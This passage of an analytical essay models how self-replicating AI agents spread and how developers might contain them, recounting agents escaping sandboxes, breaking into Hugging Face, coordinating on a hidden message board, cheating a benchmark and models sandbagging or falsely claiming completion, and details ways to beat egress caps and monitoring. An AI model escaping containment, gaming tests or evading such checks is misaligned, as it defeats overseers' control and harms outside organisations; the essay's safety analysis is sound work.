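AI replicas may well be closer to the changing worm, since agents choose their own methods and set up each copy differently. Defenders would then have to find replicas one by one and disable the average replica before it first copies itself successfully. In the illustrative example, they would have two and a half days to do this, compared with 20 minutes for Code-Red, but a company that takes ten days to notice an intrusion would still be too slow.

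Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. They gave the filters a two-hour reaction time and installed them at the edges of customer networks in 75% of the separately run networks that make up the internet. Code-Red still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept that share below 5%, because so much traffic between other networks passes through those providers.

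Although filters at the 100 best-connected providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, a worm ten times as fast still reached 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the filters reacted. The filters did not clean infected machines, so those machines could keep trying the few open paths for the full 24 hours. In the model's terms, *L* had no limit within that time, so even a tiny *p* was enough for the worm to keep spreading.

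Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit how often each machine may contact new ones. They note that this could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, but that its growth would remain exponential. That result rests on the same assumption, that nobody removes infected machines. Slowing replication is far more useful when defenders also remove replicas. If they disable replicas after ten days on average, a tenfold cut in attempts takes R from 4 to 0.4, and the outbreak ends.

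### Agents that work together

So far we have assumed that each replica works alone. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) ask what changes when replicas cooperate. Without cooperation, their growth equation is essentially the one above, and a population of ten thousand agents would dwindle under the same conditions as a population of ten.

With cooperation, all *N* agents work on a joint attempt to add more agents, and its chance of success rises with their number:

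*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N* / *N*₀)^(−β)

Here *p*₀ is the success rate measured in a test with *N*₀ agents, and β describes how much they gain from working together. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, but the population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses. They set β at 0.035, which means that doubling the number of agents lowers the chance of failure only slightly, from 90% to about 88%. These small gains add up. The success rate reaches 20% at:

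16 × (0.9 / 0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463 agents

A group of fewer than 463 agents shrinks and a larger one grows, even though the agents in the larger group are no more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the biologist Warder Clyde Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

Such a threshold would make a mass shutdown more valuable. In the simple model, removing 90% of replicas once, without changing anything else, sets the population back by less than eight days. If the replicas depend on cooperation, a shutdown that leaves fewer than 463 could end the outbreak. The danger is that a developer might test 16 agents, see that they cannot sustain themselves, and then deploy thousands. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and measuring how their success rate changes. They note that OpenAI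 has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that one joint success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. This is plausible if the agents find a weakness in widely used software, because each can then use it on a different machine. It is much less plausible if success means getting into one server. A large group would then gain the same few places to run as a small one while losing many more members, so its growth would level off. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that suitable machines do not run out and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one.

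The threshold of 463 agents is also very sensitive to β. Doubling β lowers it to 86, and halving β raises it to about 13,400. Nobody has measured β for replication. Crawley and Tanaka present the theory as a framework for experiments and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold.

### Where 13,000 replicas in 12 hours comes from

In one scenario of Palisade Research's simulator, Claude Opus produced 13,000 replicas within 12 hours. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator uses laboratory replication times and success rates, lets every copy make further copies, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets.

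A rough calculation gives almost the same total. If every replica makes an attempt every 45 minutes, succeeds 81% of the time and is never disabled, the population grows by a factor of 1.81 in each of 16 rounds, so one replica becomes about 13,000 after 12 hours. The simulator may not work exactly this way, but the calculation shows how much the total depends on the inputs. At an hour per attempt, the slowest replication time that Air and colleagues give, the total is about 1,200. At half an hour, the fastest, it is about 1.5 million.

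The 81% is even more questionable as a rate for every generation, because Opus 4.6 achieved it and the Qwen model it installed managed only 19%. If Opus keeps replicating at 81% and the Qwen copies replicate at 19%, the same 16 rounds produce about 65 replicas. To reach 13,000, the copies would have to replicate as well as Opus.

The Decoder reports that Palisade calls its scenario an upper limit because the laboratory tests were much easier than a real attack. The assumption of unlimited targets also quickly becomes absurd, since the rough calculation gives more than 170 million replicas after another 12 hours, each on a machine with data-centre graphics chips. The scenario is more useful as a warning that a defence that begins the next morning could be too late where suitable targets are plentiful.

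### What the model leaves out

In the model, *a*, *p* and *L* are fixed, but agents can adapt. Replicas can retry failed attempts, as in Guan and colleagues' worm, so a check that stops 60% of first attempts may stop a smaller share of later ones. Quick refusals can also free an agent to try more often, so a rise in *a* partly offsets the fall in *p*. Defenders adapt too, and may be able to find the remaining copies faster once they understand how a replicator works.

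A replica that lies dormant for several months is hard to detect, and it may start copying again after defenders have relaxed their checks. Because *L* is an average, even a few such copies can raise it substantially. Suppose defenders find 90% of replicas after one day but need 91 days for the rest. The average is still 10 days, and if the long-lived replicas remain active, R is still 4. Halving the detection time for the easy cases would barely change the average. The median detection time that security firms often publish is a poor substitute for *L*, since it barely reflects the intrusions that go unnoticed longest.

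Real networks are also uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that pass from one agent's memory to another's, found that a few agents did most of the spreading. In one case, the three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others directly, and R later fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran short. The average R doesn't show this unevenness. If one replica in ten makes 40 copies and the other nine make none, R is 4, but most outbreaks that start from a single replica end at once, while the rest grow very quickly. Defenders who can identify the well-connected machines or agents in advance could stop an outbreak by protecting far fewer than 75% of them.

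The largest gap is in what is known about the values of *a*, *p* and *L*. If each could be half or double its value in the example, R could be anywhere from 0.5 to 32. Replication would die out without any further checks if R were 0.5, but checks would have to stop about 97% of attempts if it were 32. Laboratory experiments have begun to narrow the range for *p*, at least on easy targets, but they cannot show how long a replica would survive on a stranger's machine.

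## Can a developer stop replication inside its own systems?

A developer that keeps its weights private owns the machines that store them and the network they would have to cross, so it has the best chance of keeping a copy from getting out. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took twelve days to work out what had happened. OpenAI has not reported that the agents copied any weights, but a self-replicating agent would have to get past many of the same safeguards, so the incident is evidence of how well they work.

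### Why the first check belongs before training

A check at release comes too late because models now act as agents during training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. During these attempts, the model may be able to use a command line, browse the web and install software.

OpenAI describes an early example in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026). On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to break into an internal service to get online, and failed. Nobody had asked it to attack anything, and the task was unrelated to security.

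An agent under test may be more dangerous than the version customers eventually get. OpenAI, for example, ran its cybersecurity tests without the filters that block dangerous activity in its products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

Employees also use models before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks, after failures that its pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

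OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. But OpenAI did not conclude until 7 August that one of its models, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Agents running on other models had broken into Hugging Face almost four weeks earlier, so a rule that applies only from Critical would have taken effect too late.

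### What each safeguard stops

**Isolated test networks** are meant to stop an agent from finding a target. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off software environment with no route to other machines. But the agent usually needs to install software or look something up, so the developer connects the sandbox to a few internal services. Any of these services that can reach the internet is a possible way out.

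**Egress controls** can include an allowlist, which blocks every destination the developer has not approved. Three US agencies recommended one in October 2026, in voluntary guidance described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for advanced AI). The agencies also advised developers to watch closely any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. Unmonitored runs matter because an agent can replicate without sending anything out, by secretly starting a copy of itself on the developer's own chips.

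**Limits on who and what can read the weights** may offer the best balance of protection and usefulness of all these safeguards. An agent does not need to read its own weights, because a separate server loads the file and runs the model, and the agent's tools only have to exchange text with that server. A developer can therefore block the tools from reading the file without making the agent less useful.

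*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the think tank RAND, defines five levels of protection by the attacker each should withstand, from amateurs at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Level 3 already takes insiders into account. An agent under test is more like an insider than an outside attacker, since it starts on the developer's network with working login details. A developer with excellent defences against outsiders could still be vulnerable if agents' tools run close to where the weights are stored.

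A developer also has to know where every copy of a model is. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the saved versions of its research model from their original locations into restricted storage. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down, but six days later OpenAI found another version still running.

**Short-lived credentials** make stolen login details useless after minutes or hours. In July, agents at OpenAI obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. Many research jobs also shared one login for an internal service, which would have made it hard to cut off a single agent. But expiry doesn't help if an agent obtains the key used to issue credentials. On 19 July, a second group of agents found such a key among files that earlier agents had left, and used it to give themselves administrator rights again.

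**A cap on how many agents may start** limits R inside the developer's own systems, as in Takashita's simulations. It would probably have done little in July, because OpenAI's own tests had started the agents. The developer also has to enforce the cap from somewhere the agents cannot reach. On 19 July, agents gained full control of a system that starts and stops programs in OpenAI's research environment, and an agent with that control might be able to raise the cap or turn it off.

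**Halting a run** works against every kind of replication, provided no copy has yet left the developer's systems. It requires someone to notice the replication in time, have the authority to stop the run, and be willing to use that authority.

### How long the weights take to leave

An egress control can buy time by slowing all outgoing traffic. The time a file needs is its size divided by the speed, so the cap is slow enough only if:

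speed < file size / time to detect the transfer

The figures below are illustrative. The middle row uses the largest model in Air and colleagues' experiment, and the last row assumes nine billion parameters compressed to half a byte each. The right-hand column gives the cap that would make the transfer take ten days, which Air and colleagues cite as the median time to notice an intrusion.

| Size of weights | Time to leave at 1 MB per second | Cap for a ten-day transfer |
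| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 TB | 23 days | 2.3 MB per second |
| 119 GB | 33 hours | 0.14 MB per second |
| 4.5 GB | 75 minutes | 0.005 MB per second |

A research cluster could perhaps operate with a cap of 2.3 MB per second. The cap for the smallest model is slower than a dial-up modem, and ordinary logs and status messages could easily exceed it. As smaller models become capable enough to replicate, a developer can rely less on slowing transfers and has to detect them sooner. If it can detect and stop a transfer within an hour, a cap of 1 MB per second is low enough even for the 4.5 GB file, because at most 3.6 GB will have left.

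The cap must apply to total outgoing traffic. If each of 1,200 agents had its own allowance of 1 MB per second and sent a different part of the file, together they could move 2 TB in 28 minutes.

An agent might also send out its harness and instructions without its weights, to run on an open-weight model elsewhere. A cap on transfer speed would not stop files that small. The copy would probably be weaker than the original, as it was in Air and colleagues' experiment, where Claude installed Qwen models. Guarding the weights can therefore keep a developer's strongest agent from spreading at full strength, even if it cannot stop the agent from starting a less capable one.

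### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The July incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Most of the activity came from agents running on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never planned to release it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

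The test included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not find a solution looked for the answers instead, and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they did have access to an internal service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. The agents found a previously unknown weakness in this service and used it to get online. When one agent tried to connect directly on 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it, and the agent then went through the package service.

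Once online, the agents found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to take over part of its infrastructure. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was working out what it could do and being fairly cautious about it.

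The agents also cooperated in a way that their separate sandboxes should have prevented. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to a summary of the same title by one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

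OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team saw signs of it around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service and probed the research network | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
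| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover and took the service offline |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again through a different weakness | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of more internal systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them with the break-in |

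Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Detection was slow, with eleven days between the agents' return to the internet and the alert on 19 July. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies did not find that they were probably investigating the same incident until 20 July, when they compared stolen login details.

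There is less independent evidence about the earlier warnings because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The public account of May and June comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

According to OpenAI, the agents took credentials, private code and test data from Hugging Face. The company reports no copying of model weights, so the agents did not replicate by the definition used here. They did complete the first two stages of spread, which are finding a target and running code on it.

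At 1 MB per second, agents could send out 950 GB in eleven days, enough for seven full copies of a 119 GB model but less than half of a 2 TB one. This assumes that the agents could read the weights, and OpenAI has not reported that they could. The incident therefore shows that egress controls and detection failed, but not how well the weights themselves were protected.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that running agents with the instructions and harness used in its products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran these checks after the breach, when it knew what to look for, and a new kind of escape would be a harder test.

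### Further escapes and pauses

Other developers had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

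OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes the company made over the summer. The company paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also required stronger sandboxes and separated riskier work from the internet, so that compromising one service should not be enough for an agent to get out.

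OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. Automated detectors now examine each piece of text as the model produces it and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

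An hour is a great improvement on eleven days, but one copy took about that long in Air and colleagues' chain across four machines. The hour also starts only when the monitors detect something.

On 20 September, another agent got out of a training environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, reaching an outside chatbot through a configuration error. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. Two months of stricter security had not removed every way out, although Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* gives no indication that this agent attacked anyone.

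During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. It had cut most internet connections after July but kept a few services for logging, measurement and logins. In almost all of these services, the agents found weaknesses that gave limited internet access, Business Standard reports. They also found ways to break out of virtual machines and a hidden way for isolated agents to communicate. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says that none of the routes to the internet was easy to use without its monitors noticing. But METR and Redwood found several more weaknesses, Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

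OpenAI now trains its frontier models (its most advanced ones) offline, with saved web pages in place of the live internet. This makes a containment checkpoint much easier to run, because when agents have no legitimate reason to go online, a defender can treat any outside connection as a warning instead of having to pick out the harmful ones. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access" but has not explained what those safeguards would be, so it is unclear how long the restriction will last.

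The approach also does little to contain models that employees use in daily work, since these often need outside access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that sandboxing matters most in training, and that the company relies more on monitoring and the model's own good behaviour as a model's access widens. OpenAI now monitors all internal use that involves tools. A model might therefore be harder to contain in internal use than in training, even though it has passed more tests by then.

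### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

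In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 卜 describes how OpenAI's version would work. The team behind a run argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are good enough. Someone else then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If a newly discovered weakness might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

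Some of these rules might have prevented the July incident. The automatic pause would not have helped on 27 June, because staff answered that alert and decided that the test could continue. The August rule would probably have stopped the test, since the alert was not a false alarm. A safety case might not have helped in early July. OpenAI had found a weakness, fixed it and restarted its tests, and reviewers could well have approved the restart for the same reasons. The dissenting report might have prevented the incident if its author had asked why agents in separate sandboxes were leaving each other messages. OpenAI's leaders on incident response had not grasped how important those messages were.

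It is also hard to know how much a safety case can prove. OpenAI admits that it may not match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity nobody has dealt with before. A model also changes during training, so evidence collected at the start may not apply by the end. OpenAI has since added large-scale attacks on its own containment to the safety cases. These attacks should catch many weaknesses, but the attacking agents can find only those that existing models can find, and the model in training may be better at finding them.

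The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI filled part of this gap in November by describing a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

The proposal puts a check in the right place, and an individual veto is stronger than a majority vote because it takes only one worried reviewer to use it. But everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI. The company can change the guidelines, overrule a reviewer or appoint a different one, so the check is not yet binding. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure that the proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would be a huge improvement on current practice.

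In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, to assess its models during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. The assessors can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, which would make it harder for the company to continue a run on a weak safety case. But OpenAI still decides whether to stop a run.

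## Can the decision to release a model serve as a checkpoint?

After training, a developer has another chance to stop a dangerous model by keeping it private or limiting who may use it. This check works fairly well for a hosted model, which customers reach over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can restrict or withdraw access later. It works much less well for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall published weights. Even if the developer decides not to publish, someone else may publish an equally capable model a few months later.

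Before releasing a model, the developer tests whether it can replicate itself and compares the result with a threshold. If the result exceeds the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, restricts access or withholds the model.

### Testing the parts or the whole chain

A developer can test the steps of replication separately or ask an agent to complete the whole chain. Separate tests are better at ruling replication out. AISI's researchers claim that a model which can't do all the tasks in *RepliBench* probably can't replicate, but they do not claim that a model which passes every task can replicate.

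Even the first claim holds only if every replicator needs the step that the model failed. In 2025, every model AISI tested failed a simulated bank-style identity check. AISI took this as a sign that agents would struggle to use ordinary financial services without human help. But an agent that breaks into a server, as in Air and colleagues' experiments, doesn't have to prove its identity. A failure to get a model running on a new machine would be better evidence of safety, at least for weight-based replicators.

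Passing the early steps can be just as misleading. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran agents as a service on a cluster of machines and told them to keep the service available while an automatic process shut their copies down. An agent had to notice the shutdowns, decide to act, start at least one new copy and finally set up a separate deployment that the process would not shut down. Of the 21 model variants, 18 completed the first two steps every time, but 11 of those 18 never completed the last.

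Mistral Small 3.1 started new copies in every run, but always in the place where the process was removing them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started copies in 70% of runs and finished the task in 70%. A developer that looked only at the copying step would have rated the Mistral model the greater risk.

A test of the whole chain avoids this problem but depends heavily on the target. Air and colleagues used targets so weak that the Claude and GPT models barely differed in their ability to break in. Against a well-defended network, every model might score zero until one suddenly succeeded, giving the developer little warning. Testing against several targets of increasing difficulty would show how close a model is to succeeding. AISI lists whole-chain tests in realistic security environments as future work and expects the complexity of real systems to make them difficult.

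### Where to set the threshold

A developer could use the reproduction number, R, to choose a threshold. In the earlier example, a replica made 40 attempts during its lifetime, so R stays below 1 only if fewer than one attempt in 40 (2.5%) succeeds. To be 95% confident of this, a developer would need to see about 120 runs with no successes. In Air and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 failed all 47 runs that it did not refuse, but its true success rate on that task could still be as high as 6%, so a few dozen failed runs are not enough to show that the rate is below 2.5%.

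The choice of score also matters. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) gave eight models five simple tasks, such as copying a file or starting a background process, and combined success, speed, stealth and resource use into one score out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all five tasks but scored 7.58, apparently because it was slow and went far over its resource budget on two of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed only two tasks and scored 52.76. A release threshold of 30 would therefore have blocked Claude and allowed Gemini, even though Gemini completed more tasks. Raizada and colleagues wanted to measure efficiency, and the score may do that well, but a release decision should depend first on whether the model can complete the tasks at all.

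### Low scores that hide ability

A model can also score below its actual ability because of how the testers set it up. In Liu and colleagues' test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 70% to 40% when they turned on extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting. Few testers would have expected that setting to lower the score. Air and colleagues tried 22 versions of their prompt but used only general-purpose harnesses. After an open release, thousands of people can try other harnesses and prompts, so a developer that tests only one combination will probably underestimate what the model can do.

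AISI saw some models notice that their environment was a simulation and then refuse the task. Others skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious or claimed to have finished without doing anything. If testers count all of these as failures, they may conclude that a model lacks an ability that it merely didn't use. They can check what happened on the target machine and count refusals separately, as Air and colleagues did. It is harder to detect a model that deliberately does the task badly.

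Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. OpenAI assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. It used its own training methods to remove the model's refusals and improve the model's skills in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still less capable overall than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold.

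According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and agreed that the altered model did not reach High. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests.

That comparison is reasonable for a single release, because those abilities would still have been available if gpt-oss had been withheld. But if it were the only test, a long series of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could reach any level of danger without anyone refusing one. A fixed threshold prevents this, but only for the abilities it covers. Wallace and colleagues tested biology and hacking but not replication.

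Their method would work well for testing replication, because it measures what the model could do under a malicious user's control. Few developers seem to use it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

### What a developer can still do after release

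In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
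| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can do it at any time | Existing copies keep working |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | Users can switch them off |
| Monitoring and identity checks | The developer can require them | Usually nobody can |
| What a replicator can copy | Its harness and instructions, or another model's weights | Everything, including the weights |

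A hosted release is not completely safe either. In Air and colleagues' experiment, Claude agents installed Qwen models. Anthropic could have cut off the Claude agents, but the Qwen replicas would have kept running.

### Refusals on open weights

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the published weights include this training. In Air and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of runs against the first target, Qwen3.6-27B refused 19%, and Qwen3.6-35B refused none of its 31 runs. All three models come from Alibaba, so refusal rates can vary widely even among one developer's models, and an attacker can choose the model that refuses least. Even if every model refused 62% of attempts, R in the earlier example would fall from 4 to only about 1.5.

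People can also remove refusals by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. They need to do this only once because every replica then has the altered weights. Wallace and colleagues reduced refusals of unsafe requests to close to 0% while keeping the model's other abilities.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that tampering could weaken the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. They tried nine kinds of tampering and scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. Every model reached a score above 0.74, even counting only cases in which it kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. These models had at most eight billion parameters, but smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. Even fine-tuning on harmless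 data weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model for its own business might accidentally remove some of its protection.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

Some researchers train models to resist tampering. Developers of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues found that the best ones lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Five of Hossain and colleagues' 21 models already had such defences. The best of the five lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model's score on the general test fell from about 0.45 to 0.18. A developer would be unlikely to release a model that had lost so much of its usefulness.

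The defences did better against weak attacks. When an attack used only a little harmful data and few training steps, one defence cut the harmfulness score of an altered Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could prevent accidental damage even if it doesn't stop a determined attacker.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text relevant to biological weapons. Their stronger filter looked for listed terms and removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. A second version used a small language model to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

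The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the filtered-out biology, over ten times as many as earlier defences. But anyone equipped to run a few hundred steps could run many more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the bigger obstacle for an attacker. They note that one set of research data and tests on hazardous subjects cost more than $200,000 to make.

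The approach has other limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues blocked this by adding a second defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. Their models were also less capable than other open models of the same size, and the team measured biology knowledge mostly with multiple-choice questions. OpenAI tried milder filtering on gpt-oss, roughly halving several sets of biology data, and Wallace and colleagues saw no substantial effect.

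### Would these safeguards suit replication?

Filtering training data seems poorly suited to preventing replication. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model's willingness to replicate is such a tendency, so filtering would probably not remove it.

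The skills an agent needs to copy itself are too ordinary to filter out of a model's training data. The agent logs in to a server, moves files, installs software and starts a program, as system administrators do every day. Removing all the text about these tasks would also make the model much less useful for programming, and an attacker could easily find examples to teach the model those skills again.

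Filtering might do more to prevent the break-in, which requires rarer knowledge. But defenders need the same knowledge to find and fix weaknesses, and Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can work for hacking. Many agents can also search the web, and an agent that rents a server doesn't need to break in.

Even if a model's refusal to replicate fully survived fine-tuning, the model might still copy itself for someone who lied to it about the situation. An engineer who moves a model to a new server may use the same commands as a self-replicating agent. The model therefore has to judge from context whether someone has authorised the copy, and the person who writes its instructions controls much of that context.

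### The case for publishing weights

Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Casper and colleagues list wider research and less concentrated power among the benefits of open models. When DeepSeek published R1, for example, independent researchers could study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Much of what we know about self-replication comes from studying open-weight models. Air and colleagues could watch Qwen copy itself across four machines only because they had its weights.

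Defenders can use open-weight models too. A company under attack can run one on its own machines without sending confidential logs to an outside provider, and no provider can cut off its access or block its work with a filter meant for attackers. According to Air and colleagues, the security company AISLE found in 2026 that small open-weight models with well-designed harnesses could match leading models on some hacking tasks. A company could use such models to find weaknesses in its network before a worm does, although this helps only if it fixes them quickly.

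A developer can keep some of these benefits, and learn more before committing, by releasing a model in stages. It might begin with a small group of users, or let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers, where it can see what they do. Casper and colleagues also discuss splitting a model so that part of it runs on the user's device and the rest stays with the developer. An agent running on such a model could not copy all of it, and the agent's replicas would stop working if the developer switched off its part. But traffic between the two parts slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. All of these protections end when the developer publishes the full weights.

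### Small models that catch up

Developers and governments may want to test only the largest models, since testing is expensive and larger models are usually more capable. In Air and colleagues' experiment, they would then have tested Qwen3.5-122B but missed Qwen3.6-27B, which replicated more often and on cheaper hardware. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters can also run on a high-end consumer graphics card, according to a rule of thumb that Air and colleagues take from the research group Epoch AI.

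Small models are catching up quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and by 7 May Air and colleagues had reported the same 33% success rate for Qwen3.6-27B as for GPT-5.4. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.4 had to install the much larger 122-billion-parameter model while Qwen3.6-27B copied only itself. Still, if OpenAI had withheld GPT-5.4 because of its score on this test, anyone could have downloaded a model with the same score within about two months.

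The delay might have been longer for Claude Opus 4.6, since none of the open-weight models came close to its 81%. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that leading open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A delay of that length would be useful if defenders used it to patch systems and learn to detect replicas.

To catch models like Qwen3.6-27B, developers would have to choose which models to test based on their capabilities rather than their size. A short, inexpensive test of the copying steps could identify which small models need a full test. But a developer can stop only its own releases, and an attacker needs only one capable model that another developer has released without this screening.

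## Can model providers and agent platforms stop agents that spread without copying weights?

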